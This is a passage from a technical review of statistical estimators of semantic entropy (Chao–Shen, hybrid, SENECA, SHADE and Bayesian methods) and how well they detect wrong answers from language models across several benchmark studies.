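$$\hat H_{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \log q_i}{1-(1-q_i)^n}, \qquad q_i = \frac{k}{\hat K_H}\,\hat p_i.$$

When the count-based estimate is the larger of the two, the confusion between the two kinds of coverage cancels out, because dividing $k$ by $\hat K_{GT}$ recovers the Good–Turing coverage used to compute $\hat K_{GT}$. For the ten years, this coverage is again $4/5 = 0.8$, so the hybrid entropy is 1.42 nats, the same as the Chao–Shen estimate.

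The two estimates differ when the spectral count is larger, because the formula then uses a share of classes as a share of probability. Suppose the spectral count for the ten years were 8, which is correct if four years are missing. The formula would set aside half the probability for unseen years, although their true share is 0.20. Even with the correct number of meanings, the entropy would rise only from 1.42 to 1.47 nats, below the true value of 1.65, because the Horvitz–Thompson weights and the shrinking of the frequencies largely offset each other.

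The hybrid can also give a positive entropy when all ten answers fall into one class, even though the plug-in and Chao–Shen estimates are then both zero. If the judge scores every pair of answers at 0.9, the spectral count is 1.10 and the hybrid entropy is 0.09 nats. This entropy comes entirely from the judge's uncertainty about whether the answers match, since no second meaning appeared. The entropy might still help detect errors if a model's wording varies more when it is guessing.

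### Tests against a 100-answer reference

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The models answered in a single sentence, and the researchers did not restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, so no answer was ruled out. They gave each estimator ten answers per question and compared its estimate with the 100-answer stand-in for the true entropy.

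The questions came from HotpotQA, BioASQ, SQuAD 2.0 and POTATO ("Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries"), a set that McCabe and colleagues built to include questions with a great many correct answers. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one accepted answer per question. For POTATO, they asked GPT-4-turbo to write short-answer questions with a specified number of distinct correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", which has seven. A human annotator then counted the possible answers and removed duplicates and questions with only one answer. The 131 remaining questions have up to 722 correct answers, the maximum being for a question that asks for a piece by Beethoven.

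The annotator also sorted 100 GPT-4o-mini answers to each POTATO question by meaning. The number of meanings the model gave correlated only weakly with the number of correct answers available, and for some questions all 100 answers meant the same thing. The number of meanings a model could give is therefore not a reliable measure of how many correct answers a question has.

The table gives the mean squared error of each entropy estimate for two of the five models.

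| Question set | Model | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Gemma-3 (12B) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma-3 (12B) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | Gemma-3 (12B) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| POTATO | Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | Gemma-3 (12B) | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
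| BioASQ | Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ with Gemma-3, it reduced the squared error from 1.79 to 0.69, which lowers the root-mean-square error from 1.34 nats to 0.83. An error of 0.83 nats is still large, given that the plug-in estimate from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30 nats.

Much of the reduction from 1.79 comes from the older Chao–Shen correction, which reaches 1.10 without any spectral count. The rest must come from questions where the spectral count was the larger estimate or all ten answers differed, because the hybrid and Chao–Shen formulas are otherwise identical. Samples with ten different answers probably matter a lot, since Chao–Shen has no sensible value for them. Chao–Shen's error for Phi-3.5 on POTATO has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.55, compared with ±0.11 for the hybrid.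 The wide interval suggests very large errors on a few questions.

### Why the reference may be too low

The results depend on treating the entropy from 100 answers as the true entropy. McCabe and colleagues justify this by measuring how much each additional batch of ten answers adds to what is known about the distribution. The gain levels off at a low value well before the hundredth answer.

The gain from further draws can level off while a long tail of rare answers remains mostly unsampled. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and divides the other 20% equally among a thousand others. The true entropy is 1.88 nats. A hundred draws would include about twenty of the rare answers, nearly all different, and the entropy of the observed frequencies would be about 1.10 nats. The last ten draws would raise this estimate by only about 0.02 nats, so it would look settled while still being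 0.78 nats too low.

Token probabilities do not solve this, because the reference rescales them to add up to one. McCabe and colleagues found that with ten answers, the token-probability version was too low by nearly as much as the plug-in estimate. The two methods also assigned almost the same probabilities to the observed classes on average. Using a hundred answers reduces the shortfall but does not remove it. The shortfall is probably largest on question sets such as BioASQ and POTATO, where models can give answers with many different meanings.

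A higher reference would probably not change the estimators' ranking. The hybrid's estimates are usually higher than the plug-in method's but still tend to fall below the reference, so raising the reference would increase both errors and keep the hybrid closer.

### Why the correction sometimes overshoots

The hybrid estimate was slightly too high on average for one model, Gemma-3. McCabe and colleagues traced this to three POTATO questions on which the model nearly always gave the same answer. On each question, only two meanings appeared among 100 answers, and both happened to appear among the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05 nats in all three cases, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times larger or more.

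Suppose, for example, that a model gives one answer 99.5% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, for an entropy of 0.03 nats. Ten draws will include the rare answer about 5% of the time, usually once. With nine copies of the common answer and one of the rare one, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats, already ten times too high. The correction then raises the estimate to 0.53 because an answer that appears only once counts as evidence that more answers are missing. This illustrates the negative correlation between the Good–Turing estimate and the true unseen mass.

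Three questions could affect the average because the researchers divided each estimate by its reference value, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large ratio. Leaving out questions with a reference below 0.005 nats made Gemma-3's result similar to those of the other models. The token-probability version largely avoided the problem because it gave a rare answer that happened to be sampled a weight close to its true probability, whereas counting over ten answers gives any sampled answer a weight of at least 0.1.

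### The number of meanings as a detector of wrong answers

McCabe and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify wrong answers, using GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each model's best guess agreed with the reference answer. They compared the AUROC of eleven scores, allowed for sampling error in each AUROC, and converted the pairwise wins into an overall ranking. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each score's rank.

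| Score | Rank |
|---|---|
| Spectral count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy | 6 |
| Plain count, count-based estimate, plug-in entropy, Chao–Shen, token-probability semantic entropy | 7–11 |

Kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbor entropy both use degrees of similarity between answers. Predictive entropy treats every different wording as a separate answer.

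An estimate of the number of meanings, with no entropy calculation, was thus among the best detectors. The ranking gives little support to the idea that allowing for unseen meanings improves detection. The spectral count ranked at the top although it measures only the meanings in the sample. The count-based estimate and Chao–Shen both use singletons to allow for unseen meanings, yet they shared the lowest ranks with the uncorrected scores. All five scores in the bottom group sort answers into fixed classes and ignore how similar the answers are, while every score above them uses some further information about similarity or wording.

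Lin and colleagues had found the same advantage earlier. They rejected the most uncertain questions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers at each stage. The spectral count did better than the plain count for all twelve combinations of four models and three question sets. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the spectral count scored 85.0 and the plain count 78.8. Random rejection gives 61.2 and perfect rejection 87.0. In McCabe and Huang's later comparison on five models and six question sets, the spectral count again came first, with the hybrid entropy second.

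A test on newer models was less favourable. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared the hybrid entropy with plug-in entropy on seven question sets in *From Tokens to Semantics*. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the two had the same AUROC on four sets. On the other three, the hybrid's largest gain was 0.011, and it was worse by 0.025 on one set of only 30 questions. On 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the question set, all the sampled answers fell into one class, so plug-in entropy was zero.

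Pawar and colleagues used a different version of the spectral count, which probably weakened the hybrid. They measured similarity between answers with text embeddings and counted the eigenvalues below 0.1, which always gives a whole number. Ten very similar answers therefore count as exactly one meaning, and the hybrid entropy is zero. The original formula would give slightly more than one, and the excess would depend on how similar the answers are. It could therefore still rank questions whose answers are all very similar.

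The same experiment suggests that such small differences can matter. Pawar and colleagues also tested von Neumann entropy, computed directly from the degrees of similarity. With GPT-5.4, it matched or beat plug-in entropy on all seven sets. On summaries of financial texts with easily confused names and figures, its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.492 for plug-in entropy. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC on the same summaries was only 0.468, which is worse than chance.

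## Later count-based estimators and whether they catch more errors

The hybrid estimator relies heavily on singletons and needs a special rule when all ten answers differ. Two methods from 2026, SENECA and SHADE, address both problems. They estimate entropy or the number of meanings more accurately in most tests, but this has done little to help detect wrong answers.

### SENECA: an unseen mass that reproduces itself

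SENECA, which McCabe and Huang published in May 2026, starts from the earlier formula for the average unseen mass, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$. This formula requires the class probabilities, and estimates of these depend on how much probability the sample missed.

SENECA turns this circularity into an equation. Suppose the unseen mass is $m$ and $\nu$ classes are missing. The observed classes then share $1-m$ in proportion to their frequencies, and each missing class is assumed to have probability $m/\nu$. Putting these values into the formula gives

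$$\mu(m) = \sum_{k} (1-m)\hat p_k\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat p_k\bigr)^n + m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^n,$$

and SENECA's estimate is the value of $m$ for which $\mu(m) = m$.

For the ten years, with one missing class, we can solve the formula by repeated substitution. A first guess of 0.5 gives 0.104, substituting that gives 0.130, and the next round gives 0.128, where the value settles. The estimated unseen mass is about 0.13, compared with 0.20 from Good–Turing. The two years that appeared once contribute 0.035 each to this total, the missing year 0.032, and 1848 about 0.026. The year 1847 contributes almost nothing, because ten draws would hardly ever miss it.

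SENECA's equation uses every class count, so a single answer affects its estimate less than it affects Good–Turing's. Replacing 1851 with a second 1846 lowers the Good–Turing estimate from 0.20 to zero, but lowers SENECA's only from 0.13 to 0.08.

The equation assumes that a sample's unseen mass is close to the average over all samples, which is only roughly true with ten answers. In the earlier example with five possible years, the unseen mass averages 0.120 with a standard deviation of 0.095. SENECA's estimate of 0.13 is close to that average but well below the 0.20 that the sample in the example missed.

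McCabe and Huang estimate the entropy by putting $1-m$ into the Chao–Shen formula in place of the Good–Turing coverage. The result for the ten years is 1.41 nats, almost the same as Chao–Shen's 1.42, because a smaller unseen mass shrinks the frequencies less but also lowers the weights on rare classes. The number of missing classes matters little for the same reason. With four missing years instead of one, the estimated unseen mass rises to 0.22, but the entropy rises only to 1.43. If four missing years do share the remaining 0.20, the true entropy is 1.65, so the estimate has a sizeable error even with the correct value of $\nu$.

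In practice, $\nu$ also has to be estimated from the sample. McCabe and Huang tried four ways of estimating it and found that the choice made little difference to the entropy. The four estimates of the total number of classes differed by an average of 38% of the number observed.

They also proved that the equation has exactly one solution if $\nu$ is at least 1 and no higher than a cap, which is 32.4 for ten answers. When all ten answers differ, the estimate of missing classes exceeds this cap. Chao1, a formula ecologists use to estimate the number of species from how many were seen once and how many twice, gives 45. Lowering this to 32.4 gives an unseen mass of 0.79 and an entropy of 4.23 nats. These values are more usable than Good–Turing's coverage of zero, but they depend on a limit that comes from the proof rather than the answers.

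When all ten answers agree, the only solution is $m = 0$, so SENECA gives an entropy of zero.

### Accuracy in simulations

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on their 72 simulated distributions, whose true entropy they knew. The distributions came from eight families, including uniform and Zipf, and had between 2 and 50 classes. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of ten from each distribution. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the entropy estimates, averaged over the cases with 20 to 50 classes, where ten draws cannot include every class.

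| Distribution | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf, exponent 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A higher Zipf exponent makes a few classes more dominant. SENECA had the lowest error of eight estimators in all eight families, but its lead over Chao–Shen almost disappeared as the distribution became more uneven. This makes sense because SENECA treats the missing classes as equally likely, which is correct for a uniform distribution. A language model that usually gives one answer and occasionally gives others is closer to the bottom row of the table.

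Part of the lead on even distributions probably comes from samples in which every draw is different. The software that McCabe and Huang used for Chao–Shen sets coverage to 0.1 for these samples. The resulting entropy estimate, as calculated earlier, is 4.82 nats, well above the 3.91 nats for 50 equally likely classes.

With ten or fewer classes, the differences were small. For uniform distributions, the plug-in estimator's error was 0.33, Chao–Shen's was 0.26 and SENECA's was 0.25. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed frequencies closer together, was best in several of these cases. It performed badly with more classes, where its error for uniform distributions was 1.35, almost as large as the plug-in estimator's.

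McCabe and Huang also tested the estimate of unseen mass separately. For uniform distributions with more classes than draws, its error was 0.164, compared with 0.204 for Good–Turing. For the steepest Zipf distribution, the errors were 0.174 and 0.192, and a method based on Wu and Yang's estimate of the number of classes did much better, at 0.129. These errors are still large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

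To test the estimators on real data, they sampled from 58 collections of tropical insects, treating each collection as a complete population. SENECA ranked highest overall for estimating species entropy, followed by Chao–Shen and a later estimator that also uses the number of species seen twice.

### SHADE: combining two estimates according to coverage

Pan and colleagues designed SHADE, published in April 2026, for samples of as few as five answers. Like the earlier hybrid estimator, it uses both a count-based estimate of the number of meanings and one based on the similarity between answers. The hybrid takes the larger of the two, whereas SHADE combines them in a way that depends on the estimated coverage.

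The count-based part uses a modified Good–Turing formula that includes $f_2$, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} + \frac{4.1\,f_2 - 2.08\,f_1}{n^{1.7}}, \qquad \hat C = 1-\hat M, \qquad \hat K_{count} = \frac{k}{\hat C}.$$

The ten years include two singletons and one class seen twice, so the estimated unseen mass is again about 0.20 and the estimated number of meanings is about 5. When all ten answers are different, the formula now gives a finite estimate of 24 meanings, with an estimated coverage of 0.42.

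With five answers, however, each singleton adds 0.07 to the formula's estimate of the unseen mass, while each class seen twice adds 0.27. Five different answers therefore get an unseen mass of 0.33, but five answers split into classes of two, two and one get 0.60. This is strange, because one would expect more unseen mass when every answer is different.

The similarity-based part uses the same network of answers as the spectral count, but sums $e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$ over the eigenvalues, where $\beta$ is a constant that Pan and colleagues set on development data. An eigenvalue of zero still counts as one meaning, and larger eigenvalues count for progressively less. Call the total $U_\beta$. When coverage is above a chosen threshold, SHADE takes a weighted average of the two estimates:

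$$\hat K = \hat C\,\hat K_{count} + (1-\hat C)\,U_\beta.$$

Because $\hat K_{count}$ equals $k/\hat C$, the first term is $k$, the number of meanings observed. The rule therefore adds the estimated unseen mass times $U_\beta$ to that count. If the judge gives only scores of 0 or 1, $U_\beta$ for the ten years must be between 4 and 10, so the combined estimate is between 4.8 and 6.0.

When coverage is below the threshold, SHADE uses a smooth version of the maximum:

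$$\hat K = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(e^{\alpha \hat K_{count}} + e^{\alpha U_\beta}\right).$$

The result always exceeds the larger of the two estimates, by at most $(\ln 2)/\alpha$. In both cases, SHADE then adjusts the number of meanings for the small sample and uses the adjusted number in the Chao–Shen formula, as the hybrid does.

The first of two oddities in the paper is that the text describes subtracting this adjustment from the number of meanings, but the equation adds it, as $(k-1)/2n$. Adding that term makes sense for the plug-in entropy, which is too low on average and for which it is the standard correction, but it is not clear why the same amount should correct a number of meanings. The effect is small. The term adds 0.15 to the estimate for the ten years, and leaving it out changed SHADE's average AUROC by no more than 0.001.

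### SHADE's accuracy and its detection of errors

Pan and colleagues tested SHADE on five question sets, using open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They again used the number of meanings found in 100 answers as the reference. To measure error detection, they averaged AUROC over four of the sets, labelling errors in two ways for each. The table shows the average error in the estimated number of meanings and the AUROC of the entropy scores.

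| Answers per question | Error, plain count | Error, SHADE | AUROC, plug-in entropy | AUROC, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE's count was more accurate at every sample size, but its lead in error detection was small at eight answers and had reversed by ten. About two thirds of SHADE's deficit at ten answers comes from one of the two sets of labels on HotpotQA, where it scored 0.725 and plug-in entropy scored 0.784. The reversal may therefore be due more to those labels than to a general weakness in SHADE.

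SHADE's advantage over the earlier hybrid estimator also shrank with more sampled answers. With five answers, the hybrid's error in estimating the number of meanings was 3.52, compared with 2.86 for SHADE. With ten, the errors were 3.06 and 3.01.

The other oddity makes the detection results harder to interpret. The paper reports separate results for "plug-in entropy" and "discrete semantic entropy", but defines both as the entropy of the observed class frequencies. Their scores should match, yet discrete semantic entropy scored lower, averaging 0.639 at five answers, 0.616 at eight and 0.649 at ten. The gaps range from 0.032 to 0.087, all larger than SHADE's best lead over plug-in entropy, which was 0.023. The researchers might have grouped the answers differently for the two scores, but some detail of the implementation affected detection more than the correction did.

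### Corrected estimators detect errors almost equally well

McCabe and Huang tested detection with five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Phi, Mistral and Granite families. The models answered up to 1,000 questions from each of six sets, covering biomedicine, arithmetic, common misconceptions and general knowledge. The researchers computed each score from ten answers per question and combined the AUROC values from all 30 pairs of model and question set.

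SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two other corrected estimators all scored higher than plug-in entropy and the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities. McCabe and Huang conclude that the corrections improve uncertainty estimates for language models. They chart the lead over the uncorrected scores without stating its size, so the practical benefit is hard to judge from their account.

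The corrected estimators' AUROCs for detecting wrong answers differed by at most about 0.00055, which is equivalent to a net change in the ranking of about one in every 1,800 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. They were this close even though some of them had very different errors in the simulations. For uniform distributions with many classes, for example, James–Stein's error was nearly three times SENECA's.

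A variant called SENECA-U did better. It estimates the number of classes from the spectral count, so its score also depends on how similar the answers are. It ranked third overall, behind the spectral count itself and the hybrid entropy. This fits the earlier finding that similarity between answers helps detection more than singleton counts do.

### Why higher scores can leave the ranking unchanged

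A correction changes AUROC only if it changes the order of the questions. Ten answers can produce only 42 patterns of class counts, from all ten in one class to each in its own class. An estimator that uses only the counts gives the same score to every question with the same pattern, so a correction can change AUROC only by reordering these patterns or by creating or breaking ties between them.

The table gives entropy estimates, in nats, for six of the patterns. The SENECA figures use Chao1 to estimate the number of missing classes.

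| Class counts | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| Ten different | 2.30 | 4.82 | 4.23 |

The corrections raise most of these scores substantially but change the order of only one pair. Plug-in entropy gives an even split between two answers a higher score than a sample with eight matching answers and two singletons. Chao–Shen and SENECA score the second sample higher because they treat singletons as evidence of meanings that were not sampled.

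Reversing the order of one pair of count patterns has little effect on AUROC. Suppose the pattern 8, 1, 1 occurs for 4% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, and the pattern 5, 5 for 3% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Moving the first pattern above the second corrects the order of $0.04 \times 0.02$ of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer but makes the order wrong for $0.03 \times 0.03$, so AUROC changes by −0.0001. A correction improves detection only if answers with the patterns it moves up are wrong more often than answers with the patterns it moves down, and the derivation of these estimators doesn't guarantee this.

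A more accurate entropy could still be useful for other purposes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish ranking answers from calibration, which requires answers given a confidence of 0.8 to be right about 80% of the time. Entropy has to be converted into a probability of error using questions with known answers. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, a flexible conversion can produce the same probabilities with or without it. Accuracy matters more when comparing entropies directly, for example between questions with different numbers of samples. Plug-in entropy can't exceed 1.61 nats with five sampled answers but can reach 2.30 with ten.

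### When all the answers agree

No correction based on class counts can distinguish between questions whose sampled answers all agree. The plug-in estimate, Chao–Shen, SENECA and SHADE all give these questions an entropy of zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

This limits the possible AUROC. Suppose a fraction $a$ of wrong answers come from questions with an entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower score, so each of these wrong answers can at best tie with the right ones, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The highest possible value is therefore

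$$1 - \frac{a}{2}.$$

In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, $a$ was lowest (39%) on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and highest (99%) on the summaries of financial texts. The corresponding limits are 0.805 and 0.505. On the financial summaries, plug-in entropy and the hybrid both scored 0.504 with GPT-4.1-mini, so a better count-based correction could hardly have raised the score.

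The task also affects how often answers agree. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models that answer questions about images. Ten answers to a multiple-choice question fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 classes on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Raising the temperature does not necessarily make answers much more varied. When Pawar and colleagues raised it on HotpotQA, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one class dropped only from 89% to 79%.

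### An independent test on larger models

In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY published a test of the corrections, which they had not developed themselves. Besides the GPT-5.4 comparison described earlier, they compared plug-in entropy with the hybrid entropy on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Good–Turing was part of the hybrid and had no separate score. The table covers the 23 combinations of model and text question set for which they could calculate an AUROC, using results pooled over all test questions.

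| Model | Hybrid higher | Equal | Hybrid lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On average, the hybrid's AUROC was 0.003 lower. Its largest gain was 0.013 and its largest loss 0.027, both on AmbigQA but with different models. Most question sets had 200 questions or fewer, and the 95% confidence intervals for individual scores often extended 0.05 or more in each direction, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and a small benefit remains possible. The study also used a version of the spectral count that probably weakened the hybrid (see the previous section). Still, the results give no sign of a benefit large enough for someone monitoring these models to notice.

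Collecting more answers had a clearer effect in some tests, at least when the starting number was small. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of answers from five to ten raised plug-in entropy's AUROC by 0.034, compared with SHADE's gain of 0.023 at five answers. Seifi and colleagues found a similar increase, from 0.68 to 0.71, for semantic entropy with token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 answers and got the highest average AUROC with ten, though the best number varied between question sets.

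Broader comparisons mostly omit these corrections. Wang and Zhang's survey lists 35 black-box methods, including semantic entropy and the spectral count, but none uses singletons to correct for unseen meanings.

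## Bayesian estimates with a prior over the number of meanings

Count-based corrections estimate unseen meanings from the sample alone, so they always assign zero entropy to ten matching answers. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which specifies how plausible each distribution over meanings is before any answers are sampled. The prior is then updated on the sample, and the estimate is the average entropy of the distributions, weighted by their updated plausibility. The prior can include meanings that have not appeared, so the estimate can be above zero even when all the answers agree.

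### Expected entropy when the number of meanings is known

Suppose first that the model can produce exactly $K$ meanings. The usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of $K$ probabilities that add up to one. Its symmetric form has a single parameter $\alpha$, which acts like adding $\alpha$ imaginary answers to the count for each meaning. With $\alpha = 1$, all lists are equally plausible. Smaller values favour lists in which a few meanings have most of the probability.

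If class $j$ appears $n_j$ times among $n$ answers, the updated belief is another Dirichlet distribution, with $a_j = n_j + \alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. An unseen class has $n_j = 0$ and keeps its $\alpha$ imaginary answers. Writing $A = n + K\alpha$ for the total, the expected probability of class $j$ is $a_j/A$, and the expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{a_j}{A}\,\psi(a_j+1),$$

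where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The table applies this to the ten sampled years (1847 six times, 1848 twice, 1846 and 1851 once each).

| $\alpha$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.82 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, raising the number of possible years from four to ten adds 0.50 nats to the entropy estimate, more than the Chao–Shen correction of 0.33. The expected unseen mass rises from zero to 0.20. The sample is the same in every cell, so the differences come from the assumptions.

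For $K=4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate is slightly below the plug-in value of 1.09, even though the imaginary answers make the frequencies more equal. It is lower because the formula averages the entropies of many plausible distributions, and that average is always lower than the entropy of the average distribution.

If all ten answers agree, the expected entropy with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.15 nats for two possible meanings and 0.54 for five. But every question with ten matching answers gets the same value under the same prior, so the estimate does not improve error detection among these questions.

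### Using token probabilities to narrow the belief

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, combine this approach with token probabilities and a learned prior for $K$. They learn the prior by measuring how often each number of meanings occurs across 200 training questions. For a new question, they rule out any $K$ below the number of meanings already seen, rescale the remaining frequencies to sum to one, and use them as weights to average the expected entropy over $K$.

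Token probabilities narrow the belief further. The probability of a meaning class must be at least the total probability of the distinct answers already sampled from it:

$$p(c \mid x) \ge \sum_{s \in c,\; s\ \text{sampled}} p(s \mid x).$$

In the earlier example, the sampled answers for the four years had total probabilities of 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. Ciosek and colleagues treat these as minimums instead of rescaling them to add up to one. The Dirichlet distribution then determines how the remaining 0.20 is shared between other wordings of the four years and years not yet seen. With five possible years, the minimums narrow the possible range of the entropy from 0–1.61 nats to 0.96–1.41 nats.

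No simple formula gives the expected entropy under these limits, so Ciosek and colleagues draw random distributions that satisfy them, weight each by its Dirichlet density and average the entropies. This takes far less computation than generating another answer. They say that using token probabilities was key to their good results.

It also makes a single answer useful. Suppose a model can give two meanings, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the one sampled answer has a probability of 0.9, the entropy cannot exceed 0.33 nats, and its expected value is 0.13. If the answer has a probability of 0.3, the entropy can be as high as 0.69, and its expected value is 0.38. Plug-in entropy is zero in both cases.

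The same belief determines when to stop sampling. Ciosek and colleagues keep asking while the variance of the entropy is above a chosen threshold. The variance has two parts, one for uncertainty about the class probabilities and one for uncertainty about $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[H] = \mathbb{E}_K\bigl[\mathrm{Var}[H \mid K]\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_K\bigl[\mathbb{E}[H \mid K]\bigr].$$

If the first answer to a question has a probability near 1, a second may not be needed, because little probability remains for other meanings. More samples are drawn for questions that produce several unlikely answers.

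### How many answers this saves

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3.2 (3B) and Mistral Small (24B), using SQuAD, two trivia-style question sets and a set of arithmetic word problems. For each set, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, kept 800 of the questions for testing and drew smaller samples from the stored answers. They counted an answer as wrong if its word overlap with the reference fell below a threshold. The table gives the average AUROC across the twelve pairs of model and question set, with a fixed number of answers per question.

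| Answers | Plug-in entropy | Token-probability semantic entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.781 |

The advantage over plug-in entropy shrinks from 0.07 at two answers to 0.016 at five. Ciosek and colleagues report in the abstract of the journal version that their method needed 53% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. The figure in a preprint is 59%.

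The prior contributes little to the result when only one answer is sampled. The score then depends only on that answer's probability and falls almost steadily as the probability rises, so it ranks questions in nearly the same order as the probability does. With Mistral, a simpler score, the log-probability of a separate answer generated at low temperature, did better than the Bayesian score on three of the four question sets. On SQuAD, it reached 0.698, compared with 0.628 for the Bayesian score.

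Much of the advantage with more answers probably also comes from token probabilities, which plug-in entropy does not use. The token-probability version of semantic entropy uses them but rescales them to sum to 1, which discards their original total. Two answers with different meanings therefore produce the same entropy whether each has a probability of 0.45 or 0.01. The Bayesian method treats these cases very differently because the answers account for 0.90 of the probability in the first and only 0.02 in the second.

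### A separate prior for each question

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Dirichlet belief, the same minimums from token probabilities and a similar stopping rule. It differs in how it chooses the prior for $K$ and how it generates further answers.

Their prior is a Poisson distribution, whose mean $\lambda$ they estimate from an initial answer to the question. They first measure how much each token matters by deleting it and checking how much the meaning of the answer changes. If token $j$ has importance $w_j$ and probability $p_j$, then

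$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j \log p_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

$\lambda$ is a weighted version of perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. If one token carries all the meaning, $\lambda$ is one divided by that token's probability.

The model with five possible years gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.20, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. If each year is a single token, the average of $\lambda$ over possible first answers is exactly 5, because each year contributes its probability times the reciprocal of that probability, which is 1. But Sun and colleagues use one initial answer in their experiments. If it is 1847, the most likely year, $\lambda$ is 2.1. If it is one of the two least likely years, which happens 16% of the time, $\lambda$ is 12.5. The prior for the same question can therefore vary by a factor of six depending on which answer comes first.

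After each new answer, they update the probabilities of the different values of $K$ with Bayes' theorem and average the expected entropy over them:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid D] = \sum_K p(K \mid D)\,\mathbb{E}[H \mid K, D], \qquad p(K \mid D) \propto p(D \mid K)\,p(K),$$

where $D$ is the sample. This uses more of the sample than Ciosek and colleagues' rule, which only removes values of $K$ that are too small. They stop the sum at three times $\lambda$, or at the number of meanings observed if that is larger.

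For later answers, they use a guided search based on Aichberger and colleagues' method. The search takes an earlier answer, replaces an important token with one of the three most likely alternatives, and lets the model continue from there. If 1849 has a probability of 0.05 at that point, ordinary sampling needs 20 draws on average to produce it, but the guided search can try it immediately. To avoid treating this forced answer as typical, they add only 0.05 to its count, then rescale the Dirichlet parameters so that the parameters' total still grows by one with each answer.

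The search therefore helps most with meanings that are moderately likely but absent from a small sample. A year with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would rarely be among the three most likely alternatives.

### What the guided method gained

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral Small (24B) on four question sets. With an average of two answers per question, their method had a mean AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.700 for semantic entropy and 0.710 for Aichberger and colleagues' method. With five answers, the figures were 0.861, 0.800 and 0.810. Their method therefore did as well on average with two answers as semantic entropy did with five, which is consistent with their claim of needing about 50% fewer samples. Their reported 12.6% improvement in AUROC is the relative increase from 0.710 to 0.800.

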